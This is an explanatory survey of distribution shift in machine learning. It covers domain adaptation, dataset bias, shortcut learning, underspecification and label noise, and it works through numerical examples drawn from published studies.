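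### Matching the features

A neural network converts each input into internal features before it predicts a label, and the bound suggested learning features that look alike in both domains. The domain-adversarial neural network, which Ganin and colleagues published in 2016, does this by training two networks against each other. One learns to identify an input's domain from its features, while the other learns features that prevent this but still predict the source labels. Training therefore reduces both the source error and the divergence, but does not account for λ.

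Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, showed that an invariant representation can make predictions in the new domain worse. Their counterexample uses points on a line, but this version uses temperatures. Suppose winter temperatures are spread evenly between 0 and 20 degrees, summer temperatures are spread evenly between 20 and 40, and people feel comfortable between 10 and 30. A model is trained on labelled winter data and must predict comfort in summer.

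The rule "comfortable between 10 and 30 degrees" is perfect in both seasons, so λ is zero. If we replace the temperature with the number of degrees above the season's minimum, the feature runs evenly from 0 to 20 in both seasons, so the domains match exactly. But the comfortable days are in the warmer half of that range in winter and the cooler half in summer. Any prediction that is right in one season is therefore wrong in the other, and the two error rates add up to 100%. A model that uses this feature and is perfect in winter will be wrong about every summer day, whereas the winter rule "comfortable above 10 degrees", which uses the original temperature, would be wrong about only half of them.

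The matching raised λ from 0 to 1. It also turned covariate shift into concept shift, because comfort at a given temperature is the same all year, while comfort at a given number of degrees above the minimum varies over the year.

Matching also causes errors whenever class frequencies differ between the domains. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the model predicts "positive" equally often in both. Suppose half the source population and 5% of the target population are ill. Whatever share the model labels ill, its error rates in the two domains must add up to at least 45%, so a model with a 5% source error has a target error of at least 40%. Without matching, the screening test has a 10% error rate in each domain. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general but looser bound of this kind. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives another case, in which matching does worse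 than random guessing although ordinary training on the source domain works.

Zhao and colleagues also trained domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. In all four tests, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This pattern fits the theory, although other mismatches between the collections may have contributed. Stopping training at the peak would avoid the decline, but finding the peak requires target labels.

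### What unlabelled data can check

The methods in this section rely on different assumptions, and unlabelled target data can test only some of them:

| Assumption | What unlabelled target data can reveal |
|---|---|
| Target inputs also occur in training | Whether they do, given enough data |
| The domains look similar to the available rules | An estimate of the divergence |
| Every target class occurs in training | A new class, if its inputs look unusual |
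| Each label keeps its typical inputs (label shift) | Sometimes that this is false, never that it is true |
| Each input keeps its label probabilities (covariate shift) | Nothing |
| One available rule does well in both domains (small λ) | Nothing |

In the review experiment, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was small because words of praise mean much the same for any product. They point out that anyone with enough target labels to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. But detecting a serious failure takes far fewer labels than training a replacement. In the age example, the model would make about 15 errors on 100 labelled patients from deployment, compared with about 4 expected from the held-out training data.

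## Deep networks and shortcuts, 2011 to 2026

Domain adaptation starts from a known difference between two sets of data, but researchers in image recognition rarely looked for one. They split one collection of photographs at random, trained on one part and tested on the other, so a high score showed only that a program could recognise other photographs from the same collection. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked how well such programs would do on photographs from other collections.

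### Name That Dataset

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple linear classifier to identify which collection an image came from. If every collection were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier could only guess and would be right 8% of the time. It was right 39% of the time, and its accuracy was still rising as training images were added. Cropping the images to show only cars did not remove the differences between collections. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, for example, and ImageNet had many racing cars. On cropped cars from five collections, the classifier was right 61% of the time, against 20% by chance.

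Torralba and Efros then trained programs to find images that contain a car, one on each of six collections, and tested each program on all six. They measured average precision, which is high when a program ranks the images with cars above the others. The mean score was 53.4 out of 100 when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Each collection is used equally often as a test in both means, so differences in difficulty between collections cannot explain the drop.

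The size of the drop depended on the training collection. Programs trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 on its test images to an average of 26.7 on other collections, while those trained on PASCAL fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. Programs trained on ImageNet scored 36.0 on PASCAL's test images, slightly better than those trained on PASCAL itself.

Torralba and Efros suggest four causes of dataset bias. Collectors prefer certain scenes, photographers tend to frame objects in similar ways, and annotators use different labels for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". The images without the object may cover too little of the rest of the world. When they tested car and person detectors against images without the object from all six collections, performance fell by about 20% for three of them.

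Larger collections did not solve the problem. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeated the game with neural networks and a million training images from each collection. With three collections, the best result was 92.7% accuracy, against 33% by chance. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traced some of the differences to how people gathered the images. One collection came entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr and has many outdoor scenes and pictures of people. The makers of another kept images that resembled ImageNet, which probably explains why each of its images contains few objects. Such a classifier estimates the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, but a difference that is easy to detect may still be irrelevant to the task.

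### The rebuilt test sets

ImageNet, with 1,000 object classes, and CIFAR-10, with ten classes of very small photographs, became the standard tests for deep networks. By 2019, researchers had been tuning networks on the same test images for almost ten years, so the scores might have been specific to those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets as similar to the old ones as possible.

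For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the original had come from, matched the original's mix of keywords within each class, and labelled the images themselves. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photographs from the same period as the originals. They showed online workers grids of 48 candidates and asked them to select those that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The researchers then chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, with the same spread of selection frequencies as the original test images.

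Every model they tested did worse on the new images:

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

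Chance alone would typically change an accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The more accurate models, which were mostly the newer ones, tended to lose less accuracy, clearly on CIFAR-10 and only slightly on ImageNet. If tuning on the old test images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by about the same amount, but they considered a difference between the old and new images a more likely explanation.

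They supported this with two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set for the matched images, 3.2 points lower for images that at least 70% of workers had selected, and 2.1 points higher for the images that workers selected most often. All three sets had correct labels. The choice of images therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, about the full range of accuracy among the convolutional networks (the usual design for images) developed after AlexNet.

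A simple model explains how every score could fall while the rankings mostly held. Suppose each network has a skill s, each image has a difficulty, and a network's chance of being right depends on the gap between the two. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Recht and colleagues' version of this model gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Harder images raise μ and lower every network's accuracy, but the network with the higher s still does better. The model also predicts a regular relation between old and new accuracy, which later researchers tested on many other shifts. Recht and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation.

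### Noise in the matching

Much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet came from noise in the selection frequencies, the share of workers who selected each image. Suppose that 90% of workers would select a clear image and 60% an unclear one, and that 80% of the original images are clear but only 20% of the new candidates. By Bayes' theorem, an image that 8 out of 10 workers select has about an 86% chance of being clear if it is an original, but only about 29% if it is a new candidate. Matching new candidates to originals by observed selection frequency would therefore produce a harder test set.

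*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the frequencies again with 40 workers per image. The averages were 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with the 71% and 73% that Recht and colleagues had found. Better screening of workers may have raised both figures, but the average for the new images was now clearly lower. After correcting for the bias, the paper estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained. Noise in the measurements had created a real distribution shift, and most of the fall came from images that people also found less clear.

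### Shape and texture

A network's accuracy does not show which features it uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these from pictures and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly before they were combined. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. They were told that there was no right answer.

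| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

Texture predicts the class well enough on ImageNet that a network needs little information about shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. When the patch network was trained and tested on these images, its score was only 10.0%. When shape and texture indicated different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified by shape 81% of the time. It was also more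 accurate than the ordinary network on almost every kind of distorted image except blurred ones.

The same design can therefore learn to use either feature, depending on the training data. Training only on repainted images reduced accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image, then further on the ordinary ones, gave 76.7%, so a network could rely more on shape without losing accuracy.

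The percentages only roughly measure how well a network recognises shapes. They leave out other answers, so a network that chooses the shape 8 times in 100 and the texture twice gets the same 80% as one that chooses the shape 80 times and the texture 20 times. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the supposed texture contains the outline of an object, so a "texture" answer may depend on shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background, while leaving it on the object, raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted images had. Some of the rise from 22% to 81% may therefore come from ignoring background texture rather than from recognising shapes better.

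### Why training favours a shortcut

Texture is a shortcut for a network that must recognise a cat with an unfamiliar surface, because it predicts the label in training but not once the network is deployed. A two-feature model is enough to explain why training can favour a shortcut over a feature that is always right.

Let the label y be 1 or −1. The true feature x₁ always equals y. The shortcut x₂ has size 5 and agrees with the label 95% of the time, so it equals 5y in 95% of the training examples and −5y in the rest. A logistic model computes the score

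w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and predicts the label 1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its loss on an example is ln(1 + e^(−y × score)). Training starts with both weights at zero and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest.

At the first step, each weight changes by the learning rate times half the average of y times its feature. Leaving out the learning rate, the weights become

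w₁ = ½ × 1 = 0.5

w₂ = ½ × 5 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.25.

The shortcut has 4.5 times the weight of the true feature and is five times as large, so it contributes 22.5 times as much to the score (11.25 compared with 0.5). If the shortcut reverses on a positive example, the score is 0.5 − 11.25 = −10.75, and the prediction reverses too. The model classifies 95% of the training examples correctly, but it would misclassify every example in a setting where the shortcut was always reversed.

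Longer training helps in this case. The 5% of examples that the model gets wrong soon account for most of the loss, so training lowers the shortcut's weight and raises the true feature's weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model classifies all the training examples correctly after about 240 steps.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a linear model can classify all the training data correctly, gradient descent on this loss turns the weights toward the maximum-margin solution. This solution keeps the closest examples as far as possible from the boundary between the classes. Here the smallest margin is w₁ − 5|w₂|, divided by the length of the weight vector. It is largest when w₂ is zero, so in the limit the model uses only the true feature.

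But convergence is very slow. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) gives the rate as 1/log t after t steps. In the example, the shortcut's contribution to the score levels off at about 1.5, while the true feature's contribution grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The true feature takes more than 50 million steps to contribute ten times as much as the shortcut.

Longer training would not stop the model from relying on the shortcut if the true feature were also sometimes wrong. Suppose the true feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, perhaps because something often hides part of the object, and its errors were independent of the shortcut's. Average loss would then be lowest when the true feature contributes ln 9, or about 2.2, and the shortcut contributes ln 19, or about 2.9. The model would follow the shortcut whenever the two disagreed, because the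 shortcut is more accurate on the training distribution.

Experiments with larger models support this account. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes a test with an extra image channel whose pixels were either all on or all off. In the control data, the channel agreed with the label for half the images. The researchers then repeated some images to make agreement more common. Repeating images does not change the maximum-margin solution, but the network trained by gradient descent relied more on the extra channel.

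*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, which is how easily a network can pick it up. In the two-feature model, a larger feature is more available. The experiments varied both properties, and deep networks relied on the more available feature more than the statistically best classifier would. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that, in practice, a shortcut that agreed with the label more often was also more available.

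### Equal scores, different models

In the two-feature model, the result depends on when training stops, and in a deep network it can also depend on the random numbers used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly the same in-distribution accuracy that behave differently on other data. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the most accurate model has to use a shortcut, such as the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions.

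One of their examples is an epidemic model with an infection rate β and an average infectious period D. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. An infection rate of 0.3 per day with a period of 10 days gives the same early growth as a rate of 0.7 with a period of 2 days. With the first pair of values, about 30% of the population are infectious at the peak, and with the second about 5%. Fitting the early cases more accurately would not show which forecast to trust.

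D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million images, varying only the random starting weights of the fine-tuning. They tested all the copies on distorted ImageNet images and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

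| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 that were almost equally accurate on ImageNet could easily differ by five percentage points on pixelated images. Small differences in ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which copy would do better on the pixelated images. This is compatible with the stable rankings Recht and colleagues found, because they compared models that differed widely in accuracy, and their new images were similar to the original ones.

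The problem also appeared outside photographs of everyday objects. Ten copies of a network for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues also made 100 versions of the language model BERT for judging how similar two sentences are. All agreed closely with human judgements (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then used each version to compare "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman, and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the random seed strongly affected how much a version relied on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues therefore recommend testing separately for every behaviour an application needs.

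### Which gaps have narrowed

The clearest improvement was from ResNet-50 to BiT. BiT was twice as accurate on ObjectNet and about five times as accurate on the contrast and motion-blur tests. Two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% for two copies of BiT. BiT's copies still varied far more on most of these tests than on ImageNet, and on the contrast test they varied more than ResNet-50's copies.

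The preference for texture depends heavily on training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that, when tested on a smaller version of ImageNet, standard networks still relied mostly on texture, while networks trained with guidance from language shifted clearly toward shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift from training modelled on how human vision develops. Both papers use versions of the shape-and-texture test, so its limitations also apply to their results.

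Two other recent papers examine what happens inside a network when its accuracy falls. *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each internal feature contributed to the score for the correct class, then compared this pattern with the average for the same class in training. Larger differences accompanied larger losses of accuracy, with correlations mostly above 0.8. The measure requires the correct label, so it can help diagnose a failure but cannot replace labelled data from the target domain. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Khaitan and Banerjee, 2026) measured how distinctly three public networks separate the classes internally. This separation was 66% to 83% lower on stylised versions of ImageNet's objects than on ordinary photographs. Both studies used older network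 designs, so they provide little evidence about the largest current systems.

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared infrared images of prostate tissue sections with colour photographs of the same sections taken after staining. The study trained one ResNet-50 on each kind of image to detect tumours. Although the infrared images contain more chemical information, the network trained on them was 76.4% accurate on new patients, compared with 83.9% for the one trained on stained images. The margins of error for these figures overlap slightly, but there was a clear difference in how well the networks ranked tumour images above healthy ones.

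The infrared images contained the necessary information, because a classifier reached 83.2% when trained on artificial stained images that Oh and colleagues had generated from them with another network. They then removed all spatial detail from the original images, leaving only each image's overall spectrum, and retrained the networks. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points with the stained images but by less than half a point with the infrared ones. The infrared network had learned little useful about the structure of the tissue, because the overall spectrum was an easier feature that already predicted most labels. Oh and colleagues tried a wide range of methods for making networks more robust, most of them developed on ordinary photographs, but the problem remained.

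## Noisy labels in deep networks, 2017 to 2026

The infrared network had learned a rule that fitted most of its training images but was wrong for new patients. A deep network can also reach a perfect training score without learning any rule, because it usually has more adjustable weights than training examples. This is a problem when some labels are wrong. Angluin and Laird's method chose the rule that disagreed with the fewest labels, which worked because there were too few candidate rules for one to match the errors by luck. A network that can fit any set of labels can always reach zero disagreements by reproducing the errors.

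### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether standard image networks could fit labels that had no relation to the images. They gave every training image a random label and trained the networks with the same settings they had used for the original labels.

| Network and data | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
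|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Fully connected network, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

Surprisingly, the networks fit random labels, and training took only slightly longer than with true labels. As expected, they then did no better than chance on test images.

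Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n examples with d input values each. The network first reduces each example to a unique number. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one example's number, so it is active only for that example and those with higher numbers. The example with the lowest number activates one unit, whose weight sets its output. Each later example activates one more unit, whose weight corrects the output for that example without changing the output for earlier ones. For the CIFAR-10 images this takes about 102,000 weights, compared with 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

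The older guarantees are useless here because a network that can produce every labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes has at least 10^50,000 candidate rules. Even without noise, the formula (1/ε) ln(N/δ) then requires about 576,000 examples for an error of 20%. Yet the network trained on 50,000 true labels classified 85.8% of new images correctly.

The design, size and training method were the same with true and random labels, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that deep networks generalise well on natural data although their set of candidate rules is not simple, even in an effective sense. Regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) does not explain the difference either. Inception V3 fitted 91.2% of the random ImageNet labels with two such techniques switched on, and the networks in the table used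 none.

Khaitan and Banerjee repeated the ImageNet experiment in 2026. Their measure of class separation was 0.008 before training, 0.012 after training on random labels and 0.365 after training on true ones. But *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the weights of a network trained on random labels still align with the main directions in which the images vary, which can help if the network later trains on real labels. The two results are compatible because random labels remove the class information but leave the structure of the images intact.

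### Patterns before errors

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones and followed accuracy during training. Accuracy on validation images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the random ones. In another test, they trained a network 100 times, each time from a different starting point and for a single pass through the data. With real data, many images were consistently classified right or consistently classified wrong. With random data, the images differed much less in how often they were classified correctly. The networks trained on real data were therefore learning patterns that some images fitted better than others.

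*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, explains why networks learn correct labels before wrong ones by how examples combine in gradient descent. Suppose that 1,000 training images show similar cats, that there are ten classes, and that 40% of the images have random labels. A tenth of the random labels are "cat", so 640 images have the label "cat" and 40 have each of the other labels. The network initially gives each class a probability of 10%, which amounts to 100 images per class. With cross-entropy loss, the total push on a class's score is the number of images with that label minus this 100, which is 540 for "cat" and −60 for every other class. Training on the features that the cats share therefore moves the predictions for all 1,000 images toward "cat", including the 360 with wrong labels.

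The network stops learning from the features that cat images share once it gives "cat" a probability of 64% and each other class 4%. It then classifies every image correctly, although its predictions match only 64% of the labels. To reduce the loss further, it has to memorise labels using details that distinguish one image from another. It may then give the wrong label to new images that share those details.

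Early stopping helps because it ends training before most of this memorisation happens. To choose when to stop, the developer can use held-out labels that are just as noisy. In the example, a network that classifies 90% of new images correctly agrees with 58% of noisy labels, and one that classifies 80% correctly agrees with 52%, so accuracy peaks at the same point in training whether the labels are noisy or clean. Early stopping is less useful when there is little noise. Zhang and colleagues found no gain from it on CIFAR-10 with the original labels. On ImageNet, the accuracy of an unregularised network peaked at 63.2% and ended at 59.8%, although they used the test images themselves to find the peak.

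Arpit and colleagues also tried several kinds of regularisation. Dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, was the most effective at slowing memorisation without reducing accuracy on real data.

However, networks also learn unusual examples with correct labels late, for the same reason. The two-feature model of the previous section would have remained dependent on the shortcut if training had stopped early, because it learned the exceptions last. Early in training, a wrong label and a correctly labeled exception look the same, since both contradict the rule the network has learned so far.

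### Errors with a pattern

In the cat example, the wrong labels are harmless at first because they are spread over nine classes. If they were all "dog", the network would learn "dog" as soon as they outnumbered the correct labels. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculated these limits for the best possible classifier in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. If errors are spread evenly over c classes, the classifier tolerates them until they make up (c − 1)/c of the labels, or 90% for ten classes. If all the errors in a class have the same wrong label, the limit is 50%.

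Label errors that depend on the input can reduce accuracy at much lower noise rates, because they can outnumber the correct labels in one region while remaining rare overall. Oyen and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data with ten classes and concentrated the wrong labels far from the true boundaries between classes. Accuracy fell significantly when only 10% or 20% of labels were wrong.

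Errors in real data sets tend to have patterns. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten standard test sets of images, text and sound for label errors. An algorithm used the predictions of trained models to flag suspicious labels, and five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. About half of the flagged labels were errors, meaning that fewer than three workers agreed with them.

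The average error rate was at least 3.3%, since the search could miss errors that the algorithm did not flag. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches). These figures include ambiguous examples. Of the 2,916 ImageNet images counted as errors, 1,428 had a clear alternative label. Many of the others showed several objects, or the workers disagreed about the label.

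Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. But on the mislabelled images, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. On ImageNet, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by 6%. Northcutt and colleagues attribute the larger models' errors to systematic mislabelling, which a large model can learn from the training data and apply to new images. One-sided errors were easier for STAGGER, but a regular confusion between two classes is harder for a network because it can learn the confusion as a rule.

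### Coloured MNIST

Noise can also make a shortcut more accurate than the feature that matters. *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced Coloured MNIST to show this. *Invariant Risk Minimization* describes how to build it from the handwritten digits:

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip 25% of these labels at random.
3. Colour each digit red or green according to its label after the flip. The colour matches the label for 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set.

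A model that recognises every digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in all three sets. A model that uses only colour is correct 85% of the time on average in training and 10% of the time in the test. When shape and colour disagree in training, colour is right more often, so using shape as well as colour cannot improve training accuracy. The classifier with the lowest expected training error therefore uses only colour.

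With standard training, the network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. The training accuracy is slightly above 85%, which suggests that the network had also memorised some images. A network trained on greyscale versions of the images reached 73.5% on the training data and 73.0% on the test data.

With no flipped labels, shape would always be right and the best classifier would use it. Colour becomes more accurate than shape once more than 15% of the labels are wrong, but only because colour depends on the label after the flip and so carries information about the errors. If colour had matched the digit's true class 85% of the time, the same 25% noise would have reduced its agreement with the labels to 67.5%, below the 75% for shape. Features can also depend on wrong labels in practice. For example, a doctor who mistakes a harmless mole for cancer may also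 draw an ink mark around it, and the mark then predicts the wrong diagnosis better than the mole does.

### The cost of memorising

Noise can favour a shortcut even when the shortcut carries no information about the errors. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, showed this for linear models with enough irrelevant features to memorise every training label. Let the shortcut agree with the true label for a share γ of n examples, and let η be the share of wrong labels. A model that uses the true feature has to memorise the ηn wrong labels. A model that uses the shortcut has to memorise

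[γη + (1 − γ)(1 − η)]n

labels, which is n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η) more.

Gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest weights. A shortcut usually needs smaller weights than the true feature, but it leaves more labels to memorise, which requires larger weights. The model therefore learns the shortcut when the reduction in weight size exceeds the increase needed to memorise the extra labels. With 10,000 examples and a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, a model using the shortcut must memorise 500 more labels than one using the true feature if there is no noise, 250 more at 25% noise and 100 more at 40%. Noise at rate η multiplies the number of extra labels by 1 − 2η, the same factor by which it narrowed the gap between good and bad rules in Angluin and Laird's analysis.

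The penalty also grows with n, so more data should weaken the shortcut. In Qiao and Low's simulations, noise raised the error mostly on examples where the shortcut was wrong, and more data reduced that error.

### When higher accuracy goes with worse failures

Recht and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy on the old test images were usually more accurate on the new ones. Later researchers found a similar relation for many other shifts. When this relation holds, a developer can choose a model by its in-distribution accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorising noisy labels can reverse it.

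Their theorem is about a linear model. A few signal features are enough to classify every example correctly, and the remaining nuisance features are irrelevant. The shift changes only the nuisance features. The model is then likely to misclassify shifted examples if three conditions hold:

- The model gives substantial weight to many nuisance features.
- On average, the shift moves these features against their weights.
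- The original scores are close enough to the boundary for this to change the prediction.

Suppose the model predicts "positive" when the score is above zero, and a positive example has a score of 1.5. Each nuisance feature has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, and the shift moves each one by an average of 0.25 against its weight, which lowers the score by an average of 0.025 per feature. With 20 such features, the average score after the shift is 1.0 and the prediction stays right, but with 100 it is −1.0 and the prediction is wrong. If the movements vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the theorem gives a probability of error above 99.9% with 100 features.

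Fitting wrong labels produces the first condition. The signal features point to the correct label, so a model can match a wrong one only by putting weight on nuisance features. Sanyal and colleagues simulated this with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% wrong labels. As the training set grew, in-distribution accuracy rose because the model learned the signal better. But the number of wrong labels also grew, from 60 in 300 examples to 120 in 600, and the model put more weight on more nuisance features, which lowered out-of-distribution accuracy. Without label noise, both kinds of accuracy rose.

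The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the simulation, the researchers chose the shift after training and moved every nuisance feature against its weight. If the directions had been unrelated to the weights, most of the movements would have cancelled out. In the example with 100 features, the score would typically change by about 0.25 instead of 2.5. The reversal also appeared in simulations where the shift was within 45 degrees of the most harmful direction, but the usual relation gradually returned as the angle approached 90 degrees. A random direction in 299 dimensions is nearly always close to 90 degrees from the most harmful one.

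A shortcut is a more natural reason for the shift to oppose the weights, because a model that relies on a shortcut loses accuracy when the shortcut stops working. Sanyal and colleagues tested this with satellite images of five types of site, such as military facilities. In training, 90% of the images followed a fixed pairing between type of site and region of the world. They added label noise with probability 0.5, then fine-tuned about 400 networks with different designs, widths and training settings. The out-of-distribution test used images taken after a cutoff date.

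Among networks that fitted all the noisy labels, those with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The two rose together when there was no label noise and, less closely, when early stopping, stronger regularisation or a narrower design kept networks from fully fitting the noisy labels. When the researchers kept the noise but removed the link between site and region, the two accuracies were almost unrelated, so the reversal required both the noise and the shortcut that this link provided.

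A noise probability of 0.5 is far above the error rates that Northcutt and colleagues found. On a version of Coloured MNIST, Sanyal and colleagues saw the reversal only at the higher noise levels they tried, so a data set with 5% wrong labels may show no reversal.

The two papers reach different conclusions about the effect of more data because they test different distribution shifts. In Qiao and Low's simulations, the nuisance features behave the same way in training and testing, so memorised labels do limited harm, and more data provides more examples that contradict the shortcut. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulation, the nuisance features shift, so every additional weight on them increases the harm.

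### Standard training on real images

Qiao and Low compared standard training with methods designed for unseen conditions, including invariant risk minimisation. On Coloured MNIST, models trained with that method or a related one memorised fewer wrong labels and performed much better as noise increased, but they had no advantage on photographs.

The table shows accuracy on the group that each model classified worst. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so the worst group might be water birds on land. The task in CelebA is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people are men. In the original versions, every method could use the group labels. In the versions marked with a plus sign, methods get no group labels, only two training sets with slightly different group proportions.

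| Data | Standard training, no added noise | Standard training, 10% noise | Best other method, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| Waterbirds+ | 81.5% | 64.6% | 66.6% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 63.1% | 63.0% |
| CelebA+ | 71.7% | 65.4% | 69.9% |

Standard training came within about two points of the best other method in three of the four tests. But all the methods did poorly, since 10% noise lowered standard training's score by between 6 and 25 points. On four other datasets, where the test images came from an unfamiliar source, Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, did best, with standard training close behind.

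Qiao and Low suggest several reasons why the robust methods lost their advantage. A shortcut in photographs can be harder to learn than the real feature. For example, a person's gender may be harder to recognise than blond hair. The two training sets may also be too similar to expose the shortcut, since its agreement with the label differed between them by less than 2 percentage points in Waterbirds+ and CelebA+. Their networks had also already trained on ImageNet and needed few further steps, which left less time to memorise wrong labels.

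The networks in the satellite experiment were also pretrained on ImageNet, but the reversal still occurred. Their labels were much noisier, and the reversal appeared only among the networks that eventually fit every label. Both studies used image networks that are small by 2026 standards, so current large models may tolerate a quite different amount of noise.

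## Failures after deployment, 2018 to 2026

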